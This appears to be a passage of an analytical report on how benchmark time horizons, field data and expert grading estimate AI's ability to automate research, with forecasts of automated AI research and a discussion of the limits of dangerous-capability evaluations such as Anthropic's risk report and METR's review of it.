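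The effects of some features can't be estimated from the tested tasks. A regression estimates a feature's effect by comparing tasks that have it with tasks that don't. Every METR task had automatic scoring, so no analysis of these tasks alone can show how agents perform without it.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest five questions for anyone who uses human time, or some other outside scale, to measure AI ability:

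1. Do the tasks represent the real work?
2. Are one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI's capability enough to predict success?
3. Does the scale mean the same thing for different tasks, and has someone measured it well?
4. Does the scale predict which tasks AI will find difficult?
5. Does an equal step on the scale mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere?

Their own analysis assumes the answer to the first three questions is yes and examines the last two. For open-ended research, the first two assumptions are the most doubtful. TASTE is weak evidence against the second, since general ability predicted TASTE's ranking poorly.

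An evaluator can test an extrapolation before relying on it. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. This shows how well a curve predicts unfamiliar tasks of the same general kind. A harder test would be to fit the curve only to tasks with few messiness factors and predict results on the messiest, or to fit it to tasks under four hours and predict results on those over eight. If the curve fails that test, extending it further is unjustified. If it passes, extending it slightly beyond the data is reasonable, such as from 8 messiness factors to 9. Extending it to tasks without an answer key would still require separate evidence.

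There are arguments for expecting abilities to transfer. David Rein told AXRP that if the methods developers use to improve models at software are general, it might be relatively easy to apply them to other fields. Todd adds that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. Both are plausible reasons to expect progress, but neither gives a value for q today. To settle such disputes, a reader of the Transformer article usefully suggested that critics write down exactly how far they expect METR's results to generalise, which believers could do too.

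### Naam's conversion ratios

A conversion ratio compares benchmark results directly with results on real work, without considering individual features. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made this comparison with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, his benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's field horizon and 41 times Google's. For AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the ratios are 111 and 114.

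Naam estimates the benchmark side of these ratios by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. For the field side, he uses OpenAI's November account of its agents' work and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The ratios of 33 and 41 are "model-matched", meaning that the benchmark estimates are for the same models as the field data.

Naam also compares the same companies' field results with the strongest models available on September 1. He puts their benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing gives the field horizons:

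26.7 hours ÷ 133 = 12 minutes for OpenAI

26.7 hours ÷ 177 = 9 minutes for Google

If the model-matched ratios were calculated from the same field horizons, their benchmark horizons were 6.6 and 6.2 hours, about a quarter of the September 1 figure.

#### Checking the figures

In October, OpenAI's unaided success rates were 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. We can use these rates to roughly check Naam's figure of 12 minutes. If we treat the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints, a logistic curve through the two points has a β of 0.46, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This is a long extrapolation from two points, but the 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure.

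Such a short horizon can be consistent with OpenAI's statement in September that its system could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, because the statement gave no success rate. On the same curve, an agent that completes 80% of 16-minute tasks still completes about 17% of 24-hour tasks.

The 26.7-hour figure is harder to accept, because the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues later reported is a 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, that corresponds to 5.4 hours at 80%. Using 5.4 hours as the benchmark figure gives ratios of 27 for OpenAI and 36 for Google, which are close to Naam's model-matched ratios and far below the ratios of 133 and 177.

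The ratio also depends on the success rate, so a ratio calculated at 80% success does not apply to a 50% horizon. At 50%, the ratio for OpenAI is only 27 ÷ 2.2 = 12, because success falls more slowly with task length in the field data than on METR's tasks.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% field horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. Fitting the same kind of curve to OpenAI's March rates, 23% and 13%, gives a similar result at 80% but not at 50%.

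| OpenAI field horizon, from fitted curves | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still suggests progress. Changes in what researchers handed over could have affected both rows.

### Objections to the ratios

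Naam addresses three objections: the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some tasks in the field data may be impossible.

#### The index

Converting an index into hours adds error, especially for the strongest models, whose horizons METR's older tasks could not measure well. This error is a good reason to doubt the ratios of 133 and 177, but it matters much less for 33 and 41, since METR's later measurements give similar values.

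The human times are a bigger problem. METR's times are for people new to a project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the two horizons aren't directly comparable. In maintainers' time, METR's 5.4 hours would be 18 to 65 minutes, which is only 1.5 to 5.4 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Errors in the estimates could also raise the ratio. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used language models to estimate how long people would need for a set of machine-learning tasks, then calibrated the results against its author's own estimates for three of the tasks, which made the time horizons 3 to 8 times shorter. If an AI classifier overestimated the length of OpenAI's tasks by the same factor, the true field horizon would be 4 minutes or less. Timing a few dozen of the company's researchers on tasks like those they delegate would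 show which error is larger.

#### Differences between companies

Naam has no comparable field data from Anthropic, whose models may do better on real work. If they do, that could explain part of the higher ratios, which use the strongest models from any company. It can't explain the model-matched ratios, because those compare OpenAI's and Google's field results with benchmark estimates for the same models.

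Applying the ratio of 33 to Anthropic would still be a guess, and METR's redacted assessment doesn't supply the missing data. Naam calls on Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has published. That would resolve this objection more quickly than any argument about who is ahead.

#### Impossible tasks

Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in someone else's system. Benchmark builders try to remove impossible tasks, but in the field these requests lower the success rate at every task length. If a share u of the tasks is impossible, the success rate on the rest is the measured rate divided by 1 − u. The table applies this correction to OpenAI's October rates, with illustrative values of u, and compares the results with METR's 80% horizon of 5.4 hours.

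| Impossible tasks | 50% field horizon | 80% field horizon | Ratio at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 20 |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 33 minutes | 10 |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes | 4 |

This is the most damaging of the three objections if impossible tasks are common, and it also affects estimates of growth. With 15% impossible tasks in both months, the 80% horizon would have nearly doubled between March and October, from 17 to 33 minutes. If more than 20% of tasks at each length are impossible, no agent can reach an 80% success rate at any length.

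OpenAI could measure u by giving skilled people a random sample of the tasks that its agents failed. Each task would need several attempts, because people would also fail some of the possible tasks, just as they failed nearly half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks. Recognising that a task is impossible is also part of research, and explaining why a request can't work is useful. The correction would hide the failure of an agent that instead spends eight hours on such a request.

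A ratio of about 30 is a fair reading of the published figures at 80% success. But impossible tasks and familiarity with the code could together account for the whole gap, and overestimated task lengths could make it several times larger. The ratio is therefore good evidence that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as hours of real research work, but too uncertain to use as a fixed conversion rate.

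### Combining the methods

The methods estimate different things, so an evaluator can't simply average their results. The steps below use the example of a research group that wants to know what share of its eight-hour tasks an agent could complete unaided.

1. **Define the work and the standard.** The group lists its tasks, decides what counts as acceptable, and finds that benchmarks cover 40% of the work.

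2. **Estimate p from benchmarks and from field data.** An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would complete 74% of eight-hour benchmark tasks. The curve through OpenAI's October rates gives 30%. Until the group knows why they differ, it should keep both.

3. **Correct for messiness only once.** Field data already include the difficulties that the messiness factors describe. Dividing a 5.4-hour horizon by 28 for messiness and again by 33 for the field ratio would leave about 20 seconds, which is absurd for an agent that completes many two-hour tasks.

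4. **Set limits on q.** Experts grade the agent on a sample of the untested tasks. Here the illustrative result is a rate of at most 20%.

5. **Calculate the range.** The lower end is 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, assuming that the agent fails every untested task. The upper end is 0.4 × 0.74 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.42.

6. **Treat whole projects separately.** If a project depends on an untested task that the agent completes at most 20% of the time, its chance of completing the project is also at most 20%, unless it can retry and recognise success.

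The group would report that the agent could complete between 12% and 42% of its eight-hour tasks, and would state the assumption behind each end. The range alone gives no reason to treat the midpoint as the best estimate. Someone who needs a single number should say which values of p and q they find most likely, and why.

Better evidence about p would help the group most, because disagreement about p accounts for 18 of the 30 percentage points. Uncertainty about q accounts for the other 12. Without the expert grading, the upper end would have been 90%, so the group was right to do the grading first. The next useful step would be to run the agent on a sample of the group's own covered tasks and have colleagues judge the results.

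## Forecasting when part of the work is unmeasured

A research group that knows an agent can complete 12% to 42% of the group's tasks today may also want to know when agents could complete nearly all of them. Forecasts of automated AI research usually have four parts: a measured trend, a threshold at which AI could do the work, an allowance for work that the tests leave out, and an estimate of how much AI will speed up its own development. Forecasters don't always state all four, and omitting the allowance for untested work has the same effect as setting it to zero.

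### The trend and the threshold

Suppose a forecaster starts from the 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, and decides that AI could automate research once its 50% horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours. That takes

3.6 × log₂(167 ÷ 27) = 9.5 months

which gives September 2027. If the forecaster thinks a working year of 2,000 hours is needed, the answer is 22 months, or autumn 2028. The data are the same in both cases.

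The trend describes only the tasks that tests cover, so choosing a threshold requires an assumption about the rest of the work. A forecaster who chooses one month assumes that an agent able to complete half of all month-long checkable tasks could also do the rest of the job. Some forecasters avoid this assumption by defining an earlier milestone that excludes the other work. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" by its speed at the coding tasks in AI research, which include implementing experiments but not coming up with ideas or setting priorities. A forecaster would still have to estimate when AI could do that other work.

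The AI Futures Project uses a similar milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowers its estimate of the 80% time horizon this requires from three years to one. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that change of judgment alone moves the forecast nearly six months earlier (3.6 × log₂3).

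By August the group was unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. For illustration, if uplift is 3 today and the threshold is 33, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 2 to 32. That takes four doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes five months. This trend is based on real work, but only on coding.

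Revenue covers much more, since customers pay for whatever AI does for them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolated the leading AI companies' revenue from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Growth has since been faster, at 4.7-fold for 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold for the first months of 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). From $100 billion in July 2026, revenue would reach $100 trillion in mid-2031 if it grew 4.1-fold a year, or in late 2029 if it grew eightfold. Revenue's broader coverage makes its trend more relevant, but the threshold is still unclear. The $100 trillion figure is close to the whole world's annual output, and according to the model's write-up, nobody knows what revenue would count as general AI.

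### Turning a ratio into a delay

If agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks, they reach any given threshold later. Suppose their horizon on real work is always 1/r of their benchmark horizon. To have a horizon of H on real work, they need a benchmark horizon of rH, which takes log₂r more doublings. If horizons double every D months, the extra wait is

delay = D·log₂r

With Naam's model-matched ratio of 33 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is 3.6 × 5.04, or about 18 months. The table gives the delay in months for other values.

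| Ratio r | D = 3.6 | D = 5 | D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | 13 | 18 | 25 |
| 33 | 18 | 25 | 35 |
| 111 | 24 | 34 | 48 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of r, so even a large error in r has a limited effect on the date. At the current pace, any r between 4 and 33 gives a delay of between 7 and 18 months. For a forecast of 50% horizons, OpenAI's ratio of about 12 gives a delay of 13 months instead of 18.

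All of this assumes that horizons on real work and on benchmarks double at the same rate. If the benchmark horizon doubles every D_b months and the real-work horizon every D_f months, the ratio after t months is

r(t) = r₀ × 2^(t/D_b − t/D_f)

and the delay depends on the threshold. The example below starts from a benchmark horizon of 27 hours, which reaches 167 hours in 9.5 months, and a real-work horizon of 2.2 hours, the figure from the curve fitted to OpenAI's October success rates.

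| Real-work doubling time | Ratio after a year | Real work reaches 167 hours | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | in 19 months | 9 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 | in 22 months | 13 months |
| 5 months | 23 | in 31 months | 22 months |

The last row is closest to the growth in OpenAI's field horizon. At that rate, the delay for a 2,000-hour threshold would be 27 months instead of 22, but the rate comes from only two months of one company's records. The ratio could also shrink, for example if developers start to train agents on real sessions.

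The formula doesn't work for a skill that isn't improving along with the benchmark. On TASTE, which tests how well models choose between research proposals, scores showed no clear rise across nine months of model releases. If that reflects a real lack of progress, no benchmark horizon, however long, corresponds to good judgment about proposals. The forecaster needs a separate date for that skill, and fully automated research can't arrive before the later of the two dates.

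### How unassisted work limits the speed-up

AI that helps with research also brings the next generation of AI forward, but the work that it doesn't speed up limits this effect. Suppose a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. A project that took one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Speeding up 60% of the work tenfold makes the work overall 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06) = 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the remaining 40% would limit the overall speed-up to 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times.

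| Share of work sped up | Overall speed-up if s = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

In the illustrative project, tests cover 54% of the working time. If AI sped up only that work, the other 46% would take as long as before, so the project could go at most 1 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 2.2 times as fast. A forecaster who expects a tenfold speed-up is therefore assuming that AI will also speed up the untested work, whether or not they say so.

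A forecaster also has to avoid counting the feedback twice. Developers were already using AI while horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, so that rate includes the effect of that help. Only additional help would shorten the doubling time. If it made progress 50% faster, the doubling time would fall to 2.4 months, and the 22-month wait in the middle row of the previous table would become 15 months.

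#### Anthropic's eightfold rise in code

Anthropic reported that its average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, tried to estimate how much more research this implies. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not sped up anything else.

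If every piece of research needed fixed amounts of code and other work, the bottleneck formula would apply with f = 0.5. Even instant coding would then only double research and code output, which makes an eightfold rise in code impossible. So either researchers now use more code for each piece of research, or much of the new code is worth little.

Kwa's simplest model reflects the first view. It treats research output as the square root of the product of code and other work, so an eightfold rise in code gives √8 = 2.8 times as much research per person. A more general version has a parameter σ for how easily code can replace other work. At σ = 0, code can't replace other work, and the model becomes the bottleneck formula. The table shows the effect of the same rise in code at higher values of σ, if researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

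| σ | Coding speed per hour | Time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The research output hardly changes. If code is a poor replacement for other work, coding must have become extremely fast, which frees time for everything else. If it is a good replacement, researchers have moved most of their time into coding, and a smaller gain in speed explains the same rise. Anthropic could narrow down σ, which measures how well code replaces other work, by recording how much time its researchers now spend on code.

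The value of the new code is much less certain. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold and the gain in research to 2.1-fold. One of his METR colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might have very little value. In that case, useful code would rise 2.7-fold and research 1.6-fold.

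Kwa replies that output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so longer code probably explains little of the later rise. He estimates a gain of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. An easy test would be to have an AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, then compare how much is left.

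A gain per researcher is also larger than the resulting gain in the overall pace of research, because experiments need computing power. Kwa uses a formula in which the pace is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain.

#### Reorganising work around the bottleneck

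When one stage becomes much faster, researchers can change how they do the others. Suppose a researcher spends five days choosing among five designs, then five days implementing the chosen one. If an agent can implement a design in half a day, the project takes 5.5 days, which is 1.8 times as fast and within the formula's limit of 2. But the researcher could think for one day, have the agent build all five designs in turn, and compare the results. The project would then take 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 days, which is 2.9 times as fast.

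This plan replaces judgment with testing, so it works best where results are easy to compare. It also needs five times as many experiments, which may be unaffordable when each is a large training run, and it can't supply a good design that nobody has thought of. An engineer who responded to Kwa's analysis said that agents let the team test more product ideas for less money, but that the team still found good ones about as often as before. The bottleneck formula is therefore too pessimistic about work that researchers can turn into experiments, and more reliable for choices such as what to study.

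### Forecasts from the acceleration at Anthropic

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before changed several forecasts in November 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

She argues that AI progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and that only algorithmic progress has sped up. It must therefore be more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Her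 final estimate, which is very uncertain, is a tenfold speedup in labour, close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

Each step magnifies any error in METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The table repeats the first two steps, assuming that compute accounted for half of the earlier progress and has not sped up.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in labour |
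|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

By the bottleneck formula, a tenfold gain in labour would also require AI to speed up more than 90% of what researchers do, including untested work. Cotra accepts this and compares the gain to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. But METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Both can be true if researchers have reorganised their work, or if AI helps with those parts without leading them. Progress on the benchmarks may also overstate progress in general, in which case less labour would be needed to explain the actual progress.

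If more capable AI keeps speeding up researchers, the gains compound, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation goes furthest beyond the evidence, because every round of feedback has to speed up both the work that tests cover and the work they don't.

A few days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say METR's figures imply that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Using several methods, they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of this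 happening before 2029. They also now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the labour gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
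| Growth in research gains per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software progress alone can run away | Some time in 2027 |
| Their own model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These dates agree closely, but most of the methods use METR's report or data from Anthropic, so they would share any error in those sources. Staff may also overestimate their gains, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge.

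The February date depends on an unlikely set of runs. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model gave under a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Restricting the model to such runs discards more than 96% of its original forecast and takes METR's estimate as correct. Suppose instead that METR was ten times as likely to report this figure if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as it was otherwise. Someone who had believed the 4% should then raise it to

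(0.04 × 10) ÷ (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) = 29%

The 4% may simply have been a poor forecast. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions.

In the forecasting model's median run with a 1.7-fold speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That estimate is based on the pace of progress. On TASTE, which measures research taste directly, the best AI still trailed the researchers. The test is too small and narrow to refute the model, but its result is a reason to want a better direct measurement before relying on the February date.

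Forecasts from Anthropic's automation data also depend on the curve used to extrapolate. Claude led about 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. If that share keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 90% in late 2027. If its log-odds rise in a straight line instead, it reaches 90% around February 2027. Neither curve reflects which tasks are left. If the remaining tasks are mainly those that need judgment, growth could slow well before 90%.

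Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that the news surprised so many people, since the companies had been describing a speed-up for some time. He notes that someone who sees only the public models could still argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The case for continuing acceleration is stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so outsiders' forecasts can be out of date regardless of which tasks the tests cover.

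### How general the acceleration is

Epoch AI warned in April that its evidence of acceleration came mainly from programming and mathematics. The analysis also leaves long-term forecasts uncertain. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over six months. On the three measures that had accelerated, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well. Two straight lines imply that progress continues at the new rate, while a hyperbola, one of the other candidates, reaches infinity on a particular date. Good predictions over six months aren't enough to choose between the curves for a forecast several years ahead.

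An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, set out three possibilities: the fast doubling of time horizons would slow down in 2026 or 2027, general AI would arrive in the late 2020s, or the benchmarks would saturate without leading to general AI. Its best guess was a slowdown, because developers could not keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. Horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, so the slowdown had not yet come, though it still could in 2027. Only the third possibility depends on how much of the work the benchmarks cover, and a continuing trend can't rule it out.

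Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more fundamentally that no scale of AI capability has equal units. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, but nobody has shown that 10 points on a capability index represent the same improvement everywhere on the index. The points have a fixed meaning within the statistical model only because it assumes that scores on every benchmark rise along the same S-shaped curve. Without that assumption, the data can show which of two AI models is better, but not by how much.

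Time horizons have real units, but Lewis doubts that each added minute represents the same gain in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If every minute counted equally, the 426-minute increase between them would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time a task takes people rises exponentially with its difficulty, so exponential growth in horizons may correspond to steady growth in ability. METR's graph and the Epoch Capabilities Index would then show much the same progress on different scales.

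Lewis also thinks the apparent acceleration in 2024 could be partly an artefact of the tests. METR's shortest tasks come from a different collection than its longer ones, which may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Steady progress would then seem to speed up when models moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, which happened at about the time of the apparent acceleration. Benchmarks released since 2024 also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as earlier ones, and many test the reasoning skills that newer models are good at. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, since both the tests and the models could have changed.

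This objection affects some parts of a forecast more than others. METR's estimate compares the slopes of an index in two periods, which is valid only if a point represents the same amount of improvement in both. For example, an index might rise 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. If each later point represents half as much improvement as an earlier one, progress did not accelerate, and if it represents twice as much, progress became four times as fast. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both build on METR's estimate, so unequal units would directly affect their forecasts. METR's other evidence for the acceleration is mostly unpublished.

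Other parts of a forecast don't need equal units of capability. A prediction that agents will complete half of 167-hour tasks by a certain date requires only that the trend continue. The delay between agents passing a threshold on benchmarks and passing it on real work also means the same on any scale, because it is measured in time. Lewis prefers specific indicators, and considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI in general.

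### The record of past forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had underestimated progress. People who discount benchmark trends sometimes argue the reverse, that AI forecasts are usually too optimistic. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. The comparison includes some of Todd's own forecasts, which predicted faster progress than most.

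| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
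| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Forecasts were furthest off on tested tasks. People also expected too little use and revenue, but most were right about GDP and employment. If they underestimated what AI could do but still predicted GDP and employment correctly, each gain in ability has so far affected the economy less than they assumed. Companies may need time to reorganise, in which case the effects will come later.

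The misses were also correlated. In early 2025, Todd didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between it and the slower trend. The faster trend continued, so many of his forecasts were wrong at once. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The AI 2027 scenario, a prominent forecast, erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. At those rates, changes that the scenario fits into 12 months would take 16 to 18 months. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around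 $65 billion.

Mathematics gives some evidence on whether people allow too much for untested work. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd credits AI with solving one in September 2026. He had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights. His allowance for untested work was too large in this case, but the result is weaker evidence about work that no proof checker can grade.

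The record of past forecasts is therefore a good reason not to assume that benchmark trends are about to slow down, but it doesn't justify moving every forecast earlier. Todd had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate after that. A forecaster who already uses the 3.6-month doubling time has made much the same correction, and would count it twice by moving the date earlier again because past forecasts were too slow.

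## Judging risk where tests do not reach

Forecasters can leave the date of automated research open, but an AI company has to choose safeguards for a new model before anyone uses it. Companies have often supported these decisions with tests that the model failed, because a model can't cause a danger that requires an ability it lacks.

### What a failed test can rule out

This argument is strongest when every route to the danger depends on the same ability. A model that can't write a working program, for example, can't automate AI research, so one failed coding test is enough to rule that danger out. Once models can program, the evaluator has to consider each route separately, and a failed test rules out only the routes that need the tested ability.

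Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator sees an 8% chance that a model is dangerous by a route that a test covers, and a 2% chance that it is dangerous only by some other route. The test detects the relevant ability 90% of the time, and models without that ability always fail. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to

(0.08 × 0.1 + 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.08 × 0.9) = 3.0%

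A perfect test would lower the chance only to 2.2%, because failing it is no evidence against the other route.

The argument no longer works once the model passes. A pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since it may still lack something else that the danger requires. As a precaution, evaluators usually make these tests easier than the dangerous work itself. Anthropic, for instance, compared its models with an entry-level researcher, because a model that can't do that job can't replace a whole research staff either. A model can therefore pass long before it is dangerous, and the evaluator then has no test that shows whether it has become dangerous.

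### Running out of tests that set an upper limit

Leading models had passed many of these tests by early 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 scores at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite of AI research problems. On a second suite, the model scored 0.613. Anthropic had used a score below 0.6 to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The suite's designer had set that threshold by judgment, so narrowly passing it was weak evidence of a researcher's ability, but Anthropic could no longer use the suite to rule that ability out. The model still solved only about 21 of the 45 problems in the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark has faulty tests, so even these failures were doubtful evidence of a limit.

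METR (2026) had the same difficulty in June with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's top model. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in its earlier tests. The tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability, so METR relied partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests did show weaknesses in judgment. On an open-ended research task, for example, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

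For the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. An outside evaluator without hard enough tests therefore has to rely more on the company it is evaluating.

New tests can become outdated while people are still building them. Suppose a team needs nine months to write a set of tasks and time people on them. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by a factor of

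2^(9/3.6) = 5.7

over that period. If the best horizon is 27 hours at the start, it will be about 153 hours at the end, and the tasks will have to be longer than that to set a limit.

Evaluators can still catch up with models for a while by using harder tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November. Expert-graded research also remains hard for models, but these tests are slow and include few tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 15 failures in *Into the Unknown* rule out only success rates above about 18%, and a model that succeeds one time in twenty could already be dangerous. Evaluators therefore lack tests that are quick, inexpensive and still hard enough to set a useful upper limit on models' abilities.

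### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

In a February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. Its own test suites were nearly saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and Anthropic reported that nobody thought so. Staff pointed to work that benchmarks rarely cover, such as managing ambiguous week-long tasks and deciding what to prioritise.

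METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its main objection to Anthropic's survey is that the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same reassuring result as fifteen who saw none. Five of the 16 respondents had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

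Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR's most important objection was that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. For example, AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. A test of whether AI can replace a researcher would miss this speedup.

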